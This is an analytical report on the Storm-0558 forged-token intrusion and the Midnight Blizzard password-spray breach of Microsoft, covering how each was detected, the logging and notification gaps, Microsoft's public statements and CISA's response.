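The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft reduced the danger in the summer of 2023 by replacing its other signing keys for consumers and organisations with new ones issued from infrastructure it considered safer. Any older signing key the group still had should then have been useless. But Microsoft could not tell from replacing the keys whether the group had already used one, and the change did not protect other kinds of secrets the group might have copied.

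A stolen key for organisations would also have been harder to notice, because tokens forged with it would not have had the mismatch between key and mailbox that exposed the 2023 forgeries. Investigators would have needed another way to find them, such as noticing that Microsoft had no record of issuing them. Microsoft has reported no such tokens, which is some reassurance, but only for the periods whose logs it still had.

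### Six months without a correction

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board this in November 2023 and said it was still deciding whether to update the post. Early in the review, it also told the Board that it believed the errors were "not material".

The Board asked about the post again in writing. Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering an update would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege, and that it would continue to assess whether to update the post "upon completion of the investigation". Since the investigation had no obvious end, that could have meant leaving the error in place indefinitely. On 5 March 2024 Microsoft told the Board that it intended to publish an update soon, and it did so a week later. The correction came 188 days after the original post, about four months after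 Microsoft had admitted the error to the Board, and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

Smith gave a fuller reason at the House hearing in June. He said the delay had surprised him more than anything else in the Board's report, and that he had asked his staff about it. They told him that only a hypothesis about the cause had changed, and that the change gave nobody "useful or actionable information". Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, did not accept this answer as "thoroughly honest". Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company. Later, according to Miller's transcript, he told another member, Eric Swalwell, that Microsoft had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few".

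The staff were right in a narrow sense. Customers who learned that the crash-dump story lacked evidence could not have protected their mailboxes by changing a setting, and Microsoft's correction asked them to do nothing. But customers also have to decide how much to entrust to a cloud provider, and that decision depends heavily on whether the provider knows how it lost a key. The September post described a specific chain of failures and marked several of them as corrected, so readers could reasonably conclude that Microsoft had found out how the key was stolen and fixed the problem.

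On much the same grounds, the Board rejected Microsoft's view that the errors were immaterial. It argued that losing a signing key is far more serious when the company does not know how it was lost, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness. Customers who believed that Microsoft had identified the cause lacked facts they needed to assess their own risk. The Board slightly overstates when it says customers were left with the impression that the cause had been "conclusively" identified, since Microsoft had called its explanation only the most probable one. But readers could not tell from that caveat that the key's presence in the dump was itself unproven.

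The Board recommended that cloud providers say what they do not know about an incident as well as what they know, and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements. Microsoft could have done both in the autumn of 2023, before finishing its investigation, by publishing a short note that said it had found no dump containing the key.

When the House committee met three months after the correction, its senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, said in his opening statement that it was still not known how the group had accessed the key (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2024). Microsoft had promised further updates if they were relevant to customers or the industry. As of 25 June 2026, the March 2024 correction was still the latest update on its page, and no later finding on how the group got the key appears to be public.

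## How a customer found the intrusion, and what the logs could not show

Microsoft had not noticed that someone was forging its tokens when the State Department detected unusual access to its own mailboxes. The department's security team had written an alert for such access and had paid for the log that the alert needed. Few, if any, of the other victims had that log, and most learned of the intrusion from Microsoft or the authorities.

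### The "Big Yellow Taxi" rule

Exchange Online can create a record, called MailItemsAccessed, whenever someone opens items in a mailbox. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) explains that this happens with any mail program and any method of connection. The record includes an AppID identifying the application that opened the mail. The State Department's team used these records to list every application that accessed its mailboxes and to learn what each one normally did. It then wrote rules that raised an alert when the pattern changed, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi".

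Suppose three applications normally open an official's mailbox: Outlook on a laptop, a mail program on a phone and an archiving system. One night a fourth application, which the department has never seen open mail, reads forty messages. The rule raises an alert even if the login looks valid. A rule based on unusual sign-ins would have missed the forged tokens, because using them involved no sign-in.

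In June 2023 the department's MailItemsAccessed records contained the AppID of an application that did not normally access mail in its environment. CISA later imitated the group's method of extracting mail, using tokens CISA had generated itself, and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating these records. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

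Someone still had to investigate the alerts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The department's security centre saw unusual access on Thursday 15 June. On Friday it saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts, rated them as moderate and contacted Microsoft. Analysts worked through a holiday weekend and had confirmed the intrusion by Monday.

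The rule seems to have detected the intrusion quickly. On 21 June the department told the FBI that the intruder had accessed its official mailboxes between 13 and 20 June, so the first warning came two or three days after the earliest access it knew of. The intrusion may have started earlier, because the department had not yet found all 13 affected accounts. The Commerce Department, which had no such rule, learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, at least 17 days after the group first got in.

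Most victims could not have found the intrusion the way the State Department did. The MailItemsAccessed log came only with Microsoft Purview Audit (Premium), which required Microsoft's G5 licence for government or its E5 equivalent for other organisations. Besides the cost, the log's size was an obstacle. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail for this reason, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. A think tank that bought the licence in early June 2023 would have had the records, but little idea of what normal access looked like. The owners of the 503 personal accounts could not have bought the licence, because Purview Audit is a product for organisations.

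### From the alert to the stolen key

Microsoft soon recognised Storm-0558 from its servers and techniques. It believes that an earlier disruption had forced the group to use cruder infrastructure than usual, which was easier to identify once investigators started looking. Microsoft did not work out how the group got in until 26 June.

Microsoft first assumed, reasonably given the group's record, that the group was stealing correctly issued tokens, most probably with malware on customers' devices. Analysts then noticed that the group was using credentials that Exchange Online creates internally, normally after it receives a token from Entra ID. They found no matching Entra ID tokens in the logs, so they suspected that the group had stolen a signing key for organisations. Further analysis showed that the key came from the consumer system.

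The accounts of the Board and Microsoft together give this timeline for the response:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June | The State Department sees unusual mailbox access |
| 16 June | Big Yellow Taxi raises several alerts, and the department contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | The department confirms the intrusion; Microsoft notifies a first British organisation |
| 21 June | The department informs the FBI; the US government obtains a copy of the disk of a server the group had used, from an American hosting company |
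| 23 June | Microsoft notifies the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers the consumer key's role and stops Outlook on the web from renewing the group's tokens |
| 27 June | Microsoft gives the incident its highest urgency rating, which involves its board of directors, and blocks the key's tokens in Outlook on the web |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for the affected personal accounts |
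| 4 July | The group's last known server for replaying tokens goes offline; Microsoft begins notifying individuals |
| 10 July | Microsoft gives the FBI a list of affected accounts |
| 11 July | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| 12 July | CISA and the FBI publish their advisory |

The table leaves out the Board's date for the key's invalidation, 24 June, which is two days before the key's role was discovered. For that date, the Board cites an anonymous source and Microsoft's analysis of 14 July 2023, but the current version of the analysis lists no countermeasure before 26 June.

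The group's behaviour also fits Microsoft's dates better. Microsoft recorded four new token-replay servers that appeared on 28 and 29 June and went out of use between 2 and 4 July. The group would have had little reason to set these up if its key had stopped working everywhere on 24 June. Setting them up makes more sense if the key still opened personal accounts until 3 July. This evidence is not conclusive, because the group also experimented with the key after Microsoft had disabled it.

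Microsoft therefore cannot have disabled the key on 24 June in response to discovering the key's role. It may have taken another step that day that the Board's anonymous source called invalidation, but neither account identifies one. By Microsoft's dates, the group could still use the key against organisations' mail for 11 days after the State Department's report, and against personal mail for 17 days.

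Microsoft was also slow to involve CISA. According to the Board, Microsoft was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause. Meanwhile, CISA, which already had staff at the State Department for a routine search for intruders, was re-creating the attack in a test tenant. When CISA contacted Microsoft to share this work, Microsoft confirmed that it had seen the re-created attack in its own systems. Microsoft gave CISA detailed briefings only after that exchange.

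### Why the forged tokens were easy to find afterwards

Once Microsoft knew which key to look for, the forged tokens for organisations' mail were easy to spot because the attackers had signed them with a consumer key. This mismatch had existed since at least 15 May, but nobody at Microsoft was looking for it.

That mismatch helped identify forged tokens only for organisations' mail. A consumer key is the right kind of key for a personal account, so a forged token there would have looked much like a genuine one. These forgeries stood out because Microsoft had stopped using the 2016 key to sign tokens, and any new token signed with it had to come from someone else.

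Storm-0558 stole an old consumer key that Microsoft no longer used. The key was a serious weakness because services still trusted it, but its age made the cleanup easier. If the group had stolen the current key, its forgeries would have been mixed in with the tokens of ordinary Hotmail and Outlook.com users. Investigators would have had to compare each token with a record of what Microsoft had issued, or look for other signs such as the group's servers.

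The group kept trying the key after Microsoft had disabled it, and these failed attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the group's access had extended. Microsoft also used the group's signing malware to focus its search of the logs.

### What the missing logs cost

Microsoft turned on the more detailed logging for victims who lacked the premium licence, but this recorded only later activity. The Commerce Department, for example, activated G5 logging after Microsoft's call and could not see what the group had already done. Microsoft could not supply the earlier records because it had not collected them for customers without the licence.

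Microsoft told the Commerce Department that some of what it knew about the intrusion came from logging available only to its own teams. The department asked for those logs so it could make its own assessment, including of its subordinate bureaus. It received parts of the department's own general audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data kept the department from fully assessing the damage. Meanwhile, the department collected the affected users' devices and suspended their mailboxes.

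Microsoft's early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and other iOS devices. The NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, but they had nothing to do with the intrusion. The agency also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised systems or keep them running to study the intruders and check that its countermeasures worked.

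The NCSC might have taken this detour even with the premium log. MailItemsAccessed can show that an unusual application has opened a mailbox, but not whether the token it used was stolen or forged. To tell the difference, investigators had to check the identity provider's records of issued tokens, which Microsoft held. The Board also found that the logs available to customers did not show how the tokens used in the attack were related.

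Microsoft's own records were also incomplete, because it no longer had the logs from 2021 that might have shown how the group got the key.

Customers also had trouble checking their own systems as far back as 2021. Foley (2023) quotes Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, as saying that Microsoft was telling customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. By then, customers with the cheaper E3 licence had no logs from before June 2023, and E5 customers could look back only to September 2022. According to Miller, only E5 customers who had configured their logging correctly before April 2021, or had started sending their logs to a separate storage system that year, would have the full record.

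### How victims found out

Microsoft started notifying organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It contacted individuals through text messages, emails to their recovery addresses and pop-up messages in an authenticator app. It also sent some victims separate notices that a state-backed group had targeted them. Some victims later told the FBI that they had thought the messages were spam and ignored them.

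Congressman Don Bacon received an email that prompted him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. Security training usually recommends this, but it did not help him because the intruders had never needed his password. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his personal email, but that his devices were secure and he had done nothing wrong. Microsoft at some point sent him a second email with details of the intrusion, but never recommended any protective step other than the password change.

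The FBI first planned to focus on officials with the most sensitive information. When it learned that some victims did not know about the intrusion, it decided to notify every account owner it could identify, and by 25 July it had identified nearly all of them. In Britain, the NCSC also worried that Microsoft's notices had left some victims unaware, so it briefed the most sensitive victims individually and asked them what the stolen emails might have contained. This was more useful than advice about passwords, because victims could still limit the harm by working out what the intruders had read.

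Legal limits also slowed the process. Microsoft could not freely give the government information about victims without their consent. When the group had broken into government employees' personal accounts, Microsoft could not at first identify the employees to their agencies, and recommended that the government obtain a warrant. This delayed the agencies in helping their own staff. The Commerce Department complained that Microsoft publicly named it as a victim on 11 July without warning it first.

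The Board recommended a distinctive alert for serious cases, similar to the "amber alerts" that US authorities send to phones when a child is missing. The phone's operating system would display it, so recipients would not mistake it for a phishing email. The Board also wanted cloud providers to check that victims had received their notices. Such an alert would probably have reached Bacon sooner. It would not have removed the limits on telling employers about personal accounts, and victims would still have needed advice specific to the attack.

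### Free logs, after a long wait

In their advisory of 12 July 2023, CISA and the FBI strongly encouraged organisations to turn on Purview Audit (Premium). Although Microsoft's mistakes had let the intruders in, many organisations had to buy a more expensive Microsoft licence to do so.

A week later Microsoft agreed to make much of the premium logging free. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, published on 19 July, it promised customers of the cheaper Purview Audit (Standard) detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log. It would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The changes would start to reach government and commercial customers worldwide in September. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that CISA and Microsoft had been working on this for over a year. The discussion therefore began before the breach,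 though the timing suggests that the breach hastened the result.

Microsoft introduced the longer retention first, starting in October 2023, and published a list of 30 logs that Standard customers would receive over the following months. Administrators soon noticed how long MailItemsAccessed, the most important of these logs, would take to arrive. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted Nathan McNulty, a security architect, who expected it in September 2024. Practical 365's *Microsoft’s Glacial Progress to Improve Purview Audit* (2023) gave June 2024. The two dates are probably the end and the start of the same release. Microsoft later notified administrators that a preview would run from March to June 2024 and the general release from late June to mid-September.

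On that schedule, some customers waited 14 months after the announcement for the log that had exposed Storm-0558. The Board wrote in March 2024 that Microsoft had charged extra for detailed logging "until recently", but the free version of this log was still in preview at the time.

Standard and Premium customers still receive different terms under the 2023–2024 changes:

| | Standard before the changes | Standard after the changes | Premium |
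|---|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days | One year, extendable to ten |
| Sensitivity label in MailItemsAccessed records | No | No | Yes |

The sensitivity label shows how confidential an organisation considers an item. Handsontek's *New Exchange and SharePoint Logs for Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Users* lists it as a premium extra. The label could help a victim work out which stolen emails were most important, but a rule like Big Yellow Taxi works without it.

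The new log type would have helped the Commerce Department in 2023 more than the longer retention would have. Counted back from Microsoft's call on 23 June, 90 days of MailItemsAccessed records would have reached 25 March, well before the first known forged token. The extra 90 days are more useful against an intruder who goes unnoticed for longer. Even with them, retention falls far short of what the US government requires of its own agencies, which must keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive. An agency on the Standard terms has to export its logs to comply.

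Free access to logs also helps only if the records are complete. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported that scripts for retrieving audit data could be returning only part of it. Organisations that used such scripts to copy their logs into other systems might have had large gaps in those copies from August 2023 onwards, without any explanation from Microsoft.

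If Microsoft kept to its 2024 schedule and has not changed the terms since, an ordinary business customer in 2026 has the log that the State Department had to pay extra for, with entries kept for 180 days by default. The customer still has to learn what normal access looks like, write detection rules and have someone ready to investigate whenever an alert comes in.

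## How a guessed password led to executives' email and source code

Midnight Blizzard began guessing passwords at Microsoft in late November 2023, less than five months after Microsoft disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion. The group got valid tokens from Microsoft's own identity provider without a stolen signing key, by taking over an old test application that had rights in Microsoft's corporate tenant. The group copied executives' email and later used secrets from the stolen messages to access source code and internal systems.

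### From the test account to the mailboxes

Nearly everything known about the method comes from the technical account that Microsoft published on 25 January 2024. It gives these steps:

1. The group guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. The account did not have multifactor authentication.
2. Through that account, it found and took over an old test OAuth application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment".
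3. It created further OAuth applications of its own.
4. It created a new user account and used it to approve these applications in the corporate environment.
5. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role in Exchange Online called full_access_as_app, which allows access to mailboxes.
6. The new applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected mail through Exchange Web Services, an interface that lets programs read mailboxes.

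A password spray usually tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Midnight Blizzard targeted only a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each, so that the failures would not lock an account or raise an alarm. It also sent its traffic through residential proxies, which are relays on home internet connections.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose an intruder tries two passwords a day on each of ten accounts, every time from a different home internet address. The twenty failed sign-ins a day could easily be employees mistyping their passwords. No account has enough failures to lock, and no address appears twice. After a month the intruder has made 600 guesses. In the real attack, Microsoft says the addresses changed too quickly for defenders to find the group by searching for known bad ones.

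We don't know how hard the password was to guess. The Stack noted that Microsoft had not disclosed the password or the number of attempts. If nobody was using the test account any more, even a few failed sign-ins would have been unusual, but someone would have had to be monitoring the tenant to notice them, and Microsoft seems to have neglected it.

Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the group at this first step. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that multifactor authentication was on. Microsoft evidently had not applied that policy to the existing tenant. It had already warned publicly about the group's password sprays in 2021, according to ITPro's *Sneak-and-peek Midnight Blizzard attack highlights “worrying flaws” in Microsoft security processes*.

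Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, objected to Microsoft calling both the tenant and the application "legacy". He called the word "a dodge", because the system had access to the corporate environment until January 2024 and Microsoft had to secure it like any other. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but he has a point. The tenant's age may explain why it lacked multifactor authentication, but it doesn't explain why an application in it could still reach the executives' mail.

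### How a test application had rights in the corporate tenant

Tenants are supposed to keep organisations apart, so a guessed password in a test tenant should expose only test data. But Entra ID is designed to let an application registered in one tenant work in others. Suppose a software company sells a scheduling tool to a thousand businesses. It registers the tool once, in its own tenant, and keeps the tool's password or certificate there. When a customer adopts the tool, Entra ID creates a local entry for it, called a service principal, in the customer's tenant. The customer's administrator then decides what the tool may do there, such as read staff calendars.

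The tool therefore has rights in the customer's tenant, but the credential for using them is in the software company's tenant. Anyone who takes over the company's tenant can use the tool's rights at every customer. Customers accept this risk whenever they approve an outside application, and careful customers check who runs it.

At Microsoft, the test tenant was the application's home and the corporate tenant was the "customer". In *Microsoft Breach* (2024), Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, reconstructs what the group probably did. He reads Microsoft's word "compromise" to mean that the group added a new credential to the old application's registration. With that credential, the group could log in as the application in both tenants. Nobody in the corporate tenant had to approve anything, because an administrator there had already approved the application's rights.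 In its account, Microsoft does not say who approved them or why a test application needed them.

Microsoft said on 19 January that the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability in Microsoft products or services". Every component worked as its designers intended, but the products made this kind of mistake hard to see. According to Robbins, the Azure administration website in early 2024 listed the applications that had powerful permissions in a tenant without naming the permissions or showing which tenant each application came from. To find these details, an administrator had to read the page's raw data in the browser's developer tools or write a script. Stamos criticized Entra ID more broadly for giving administrators no easy way to understand how their accounts, applications and permissions depend on each other.

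### Which permissions the application had

Microsoft has described the old application's rights only as "elevated access". Robbins and Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* each tried to work out the permissions from what the group did with them. Microsoft has not confirmed either reconstruction. They differ as follows:

| Point | Microsoft's account | Robbins's inference | Wiz's inference |
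|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of the old test application in the corporate tenant | "Elevated access" | Most likely one permission, AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Possibly four permissions, including that one |
| The new user account | It approved the group's new applications | It needed no special rights to do so | It was an administrator |
| Where the group registered its new applications | Not stated | Unknown, and unimportant | Assumed to be the test tenant, where Microsoft was less likely to be watching |

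Robbins suspects that the old test application had a permission that lets an application grant any permission to any application, including itself, without the usual administrator approval. If it did, the group could have used the permission to gain the right to create users and to grant the mailbox role to its new applications.

Wiz instead worked out which permission each action in Microsoft's account of the attack required. The group created a user and applications, so the application it used probably had permission to write to the directory of users and to create applications. Granting the mailbox role required the permission that Robbins names. Wiz added a fourth permission, the right to assign administrator roles. The mailbox role normally needs an administrator's approval, so Wiz concluded that the new user must have been an administrator.

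Robbins's version fits Microsoft's wording better than Wiz's does. Microsoft wrote that the old test application, not the new user, granted the mailbox role, so the group did not need an administrator account for that step. Robbins's version also requires only one unwise approval in the past, while Wiz's requires four. It may still be wrong, because whoever gave a test application one permission of this kind may well have given it several. Robbins called his reasoning speculative, according to The Stack, and he lists other roles that would have been enough, such as Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant.

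Under either reconstruction, the group could have made itself an administrator of Microsoft's whole corporate tenant. Robbins concluded that the group had "complete, unmitigated control" of it. Microsoft has reported only that the group used its rights to access mail. Both can be true, since an intruder may use only a small part of the access it has. Logs of administrative actions should show any other changes the group made, but outsiders have not seen them. Wiz wrote that significant pieces were missing from Microsoft's report.

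### Detection after about seven weeks

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), removed the group's access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January. The filing dates the start of that access to late November, so the group had access for roughly six or seven weeks. Microsoft's statement of 19 January also dates the start of the password spray to late November, so if both dates are right, the guessing succeeded within days.

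The group gave its applications a role that allows access to every mailbox in a tenant. Microsoft says the group accessed "a very small percentage" of its corporate accounts and copied some emails and attachments, but it has never given a number. As with Storm-0558, the small share of mailboxes accessed does not show how much the intruders were able to do. They began with mail about themselves, from which they could have learned how Microsoft recognised their activity and which of their methods it had not yet noticed.

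Microsoft found the intruders by reviewing Exchange Web Services activity and audit logs, with help from what it already knew about the group. It then gave customers a list of alerts its security products can raise for this kind of attack. One goes off when an application with its own permissions starts reading large numbers of emails. Another goes off when an application's use of the mail interface rises sharply soon after someone adds a credential to it, and a third when someone grants the full_access_as_app role. At least two of these alerts match steps the group took. In its account, Microsoft doesn't say whether any of them were switched on in its own corporate tenant, or whether they went off.

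Microsoft added that in 2023 it had given more customers access to the audit logging that its investigators used. If it meant the MailItemsAccessed log, the claim was premature, because customers with the cheaper licence were still waiting for that log. Stamos was also angry that the advice to possible victims included buying more Microsoft products, such as the premium version of Purview Audit. He compared this to car companies charging extra for seat belts.

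While investigating its own breach, Microsoft found that the same group had been targeting other organisations and began to notify them. The Stack named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as one victim. Stamos argued that Microsoft was admitting that the group had breached several tenants of its cloud, but presenting this as a favour. Microsoft wrote only that the group had targeted these organisations, and did not say how many the group had breached or whether it had used the same method.

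### From stolen mail to source code

The intrusion continued after Microsoft removed the group from the mailboxes, because the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that still worked. On 8 March 2024 Microsoft reported that it had seen the group use this information "in recent weeks" to gain, or try to gain, unauthorised access. The group had got into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not name the repositories or systems, or say whether the group had copied or changed any code.

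Some of the secrets belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. CyberScoop's *CISA emergency directive tells agencies to fix credentials after Microsoft breach* reported a briefing in which Eric Goldstein, then the head of cybersecurity at CISA, explained how this happens. A customer asking for help with a fault sends a password so that support staff can reproduce it, or pastes in code that contains a credential. Goldstein said this was "certainly not a best practice". A support engineer's inbox can therefore contain working credentials for many customers' systems, even though nobody designed it to store them.

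After losing its access, the group also kept guessing passwords to get back in, with up to ten times as many attempts in February as in January. Microsoft did not report that any of these later guesses succeeded. Fortune (2024) reported on 9 March that Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers.

### What Microsoft denied in January and in March

Microsoft's denial of 19 January was much broader than the one it made on 8 March. Side by side, the two statements compare as follows:

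| Subject | Microsoft, 19 January 2024 | Microsoft, 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | The group has accessed some repositories |
| Internal systems | Not mentioned by that name | The group has accessed some |
| Customers | No evidence of access to customer environments | No evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems"; the group is trying secrets that customers shared by email |
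| Production systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned by that name |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |

Microsoft clearly reversed only its statement about source code. The January statement may still have been true when Microsoft made it, since Microsoft dated the evidence of further access to the weeks before March. But Microsoft published that denial a week after detecting the intrusion, while it was still examining what the group had taken, so "no evidence" mostly meant that investigators had not yet looked very far.

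The wording about customers also changed. Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024) reported in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed* that the hackers had used credentials from the stolen emails to enter a US Department of Veterans Affairs test environment in Microsoft's cloud. The access, around January, lasted one second, and officials thought the group was checking whether the credentials worked. Most people would call that access to a customer environment. It is not obviously a compromise of a "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing system", because the group used the customer's own valid login and did not have to break into anything Microsoft runs. The March denial can therefore be accurate and still omit that the hackers entered this customer's environment, which is what the customer would most want to know.

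In March, Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier denial about AI systems. The omission is not evidence that the group reached any, but "internal systems" is a broad term, and the March statement does not define it. The only published assurance about AI systems dates from the first week of the investigation, before Microsoft had found the second stage of the attack.

### What Microsoft told investors

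Microsoft filed its first notice of the breach with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 19 January, the day of its public statement, and an amended one on 8 March. A US rule that had taken effect a month before the first filing gives listed companies four days to disclose breaches that could harm their business, unless they obtain a national-security waiver (Fortune, 2024).

Both notices appear under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", and both say that the incident had not materially affected Microsoft's operations. The wording about the company's finances changed slightly. In January Microsoft had not determined "whether" a material impact was reasonably likely. Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024) says that it had not determined "that" one was, which sounds a little more confident, although by then the group had also accessed source code. Microsoft was more open about the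 attack itself in the amended filing, which says that the group "used and continues to use" the stolen information and that "further unauthorized access may occur". The blog post of the same day does not include that warning.

A company as large as Microsoft can lose its executives' email and some source code without a noticeable effect on its revenue, so this need not be a contradiction. Microsoft wrote the notices for investors, and a customer whose password was in a stolen email could not have learned from them how much danger it was in.

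### The emergency directive

CISA took a graver view of the breach and sent federal civilian agencies Emergency Directive 24-02 on 2 April 2024, 81 days after Microsoft had detected the intrusion. It published the directive on 11 April, a week after CyberScoop had revealed that it existed. CISA said it had first sent the directive only to agencies because few of the actions applied to anyone Microsoft had not notified of exposed credentials.

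CISA set the following duties:

| Who | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that knew or suspected that a credential had been exposed | Deal with the exposed passwords, tokens and keys | Immediately |
| The same agencies | Reset credentials in connected applications, switch off applications they no longer used, and search sign-in and token records for misuse | 30 April |
| All agencies whose mail the group had stolen | Identify the full content of their correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and analyse the effect on their security | 30 April |
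| All agencies whose mail the group had stolen | Report progress to CISA | 8 April and 1 May, then weekly where credentials still needed work |

Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata, such as the sender and date, for stolen emails that contained secrets. It would provide metadata for all other stolen federal correspondence if a joint investigative task force asked for it. The agencies had to find out for themselves what the emails said, using CISA's instructions for accessing the content. This left much of the work to the agencies, though they were better placed than Microsoft to judge whether a message about, say, a network fault would help an intruder.

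The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. CISA (2024) warned that organisations outside the federal government might also be affected and told them to contact Microsoft.

Goldstein would not disclose how many agencies had lost mail. He said CISA was not aware of any agency, or any agency's production environment, that had been compromised because of an exposed credential. The Department of Veterans Affairs had learned in March of the one-second entry into its test environment. Either CISA had not heard about the entry by 11 April, or it did not count it as a compromise.

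### Which customers lost data

Microsoft has declined to name the customers, so the public list consists of those that came forward or that journalists identified:

| Customer | What is known |
|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | One set of stolen credentials, which the group used for one second in a test environment; the department found that the group had taken no other credentials or sensitive email |
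| US Agency for Global Media | Some data may have been stolen; the agency said that no security data or sensitive personal data was compromised |
| Peace Corps | Microsoft notified it, and its staff "were able to mitigate the vulnerability" |
| More than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities | The breach exposed them, according to Bloomberg |
| UK Home Office | The group took email data that Microsoft held, including data on individuals |

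The American entries come from Gorrivan and colleagues and the British one from The Record's *Russian spies hacked UK government data and emails earlier this year*. A British government spokesperson said there was no evidence that the group had entered the Home Office's own systems. The Home Office reported the breach to the data protection regulator on 2 May 2024, more than three months after Microsoft's first disclosure in January. British law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach after they become aware of it, and the Home Office may not have known until much later that its data was involved. The regulator decided no further action was needed.

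Microsoft often notified customers late. The Department of Veterans Affairs changed its exposed credentials after Microsoft notified it in March, so the password the group had tested around January may have worked for another two months. Microsoft sent more notices in June, on the 27th according to Rappler (2024). According to the Reuters report *Microsoft informs customers that Russian hackers spied on emails*, a spokesperson said that some of these notices gave more detail to customers who already knew, while others went to customers who did not. By then Microsoft was also sharing the stolen emails with the affected customers.

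That was five and a half months after detection. Part of the delay is understandable, because investigators had to search the stolen mail for secrets in many forms, from certificates to passwords in the middle of a sentence. But Microsoft could have warned everyone who had written to the affected accounts as soon as it had identified those accounts. Many of the warnings would have been unnecessary, but they would have let customers change their passwords before the group tried them.

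The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that it was "troubled" by the breach, as Lawfare noted, and cited it as evidence against Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had promised in January to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business. It then cleaned up unused tenants and applications.

CISA closed the directive in January 2026, together with nine others. SecurityWeek lists it among three that CISA considered obsolete because they had achieved their objectives. The closure suggests that agencies had replaced the exposed credentials, but Russian intelligence can still search the stolen mail for other information.

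### Forged tokens and genuine ones

Storm-0558 made its own tokens, and Midnight Blizzard had Entra ID make them. This changes which defences would have worked:

| | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| First secret the group is known to have used | A consumer signing key | A test account's password |
| Who signed the tokens that got it into Exchange Online | The group | Entra ID |
| What let it reach the mail | Exchange Online did not check the key's scope | A test application had extensive rights in the corporate tenant |
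| Would multifactor authentication have stopped it? | No | Probably, at the first account |
| Would monthly key rotation have stopped it? | Probably, if the theft dates from 2021 | No |
| Mailboxes within reach | Those of essentially any Exchange Online customer | Those in Microsoft's corporate tenant |
| Who noticed | The State Department | Microsoft |

Exchange Online could have rejected Storm-0558's tokens because they were signed with a consumer key but named an organisation's tenant. It had no such reason to reject Midnight Blizzard's tokens, which were signed with the right key, had a matching issuer and tenant, and named an application with permission to read the mail. Even perfect checks would therefore have let the group in. The mistake was the earlier decision to give a test application that permission.

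Genuine tokens leave better records than forged ones. Entra ID can log when an application receives a new credential, when someone grants it a role and when it requests a token. Storm-0558's forgeries left no such entries. Midnight Blizzard's activity should have left them, but each entry described a permitted action, and somebody had to recognise that the combination was suspicious. In both cases, records of what the intruders did in the mailboxes exposed them, because their logins had passed as valid.

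The two methods partly overlap. After Storm-0558 used a forged token to enter Outlook on the web, Microsoft's own service issued it further tokens, which were as genuine as Midnight Blizzard's.

Storm-0558's forged tokens were the greater danger to customers, because one key could open mailboxes in any organisation's tenant. Midnight Blizzard's applications worked only in the tenant that had approved them, so to reach customers the group had to find customers' passwords in Microsoft's mail, one at a time. But relying on stolen passwords also made the intrusion harder to end. Microsoft could disable Storm-0558's key by having its services stop accepting it. After Microsoft shut Midnight Blizzard out of the mailboxes on 13 January, every secret in the stolen mail remained usable until its owner found out and changed it.

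## What the Review Board concluded, and whether its reasoning holds

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The intrusion was preventable, at least for organisations' mailboxes, because one more check in Microsoft's code would have kept the group out of them. The Board is probably right about the culture too, but it published less evidence for this than its wording suggests. Some of the best evidence came from journalists two months after the Board's report and concerned a different breach.

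### How the Board gathered its evidence

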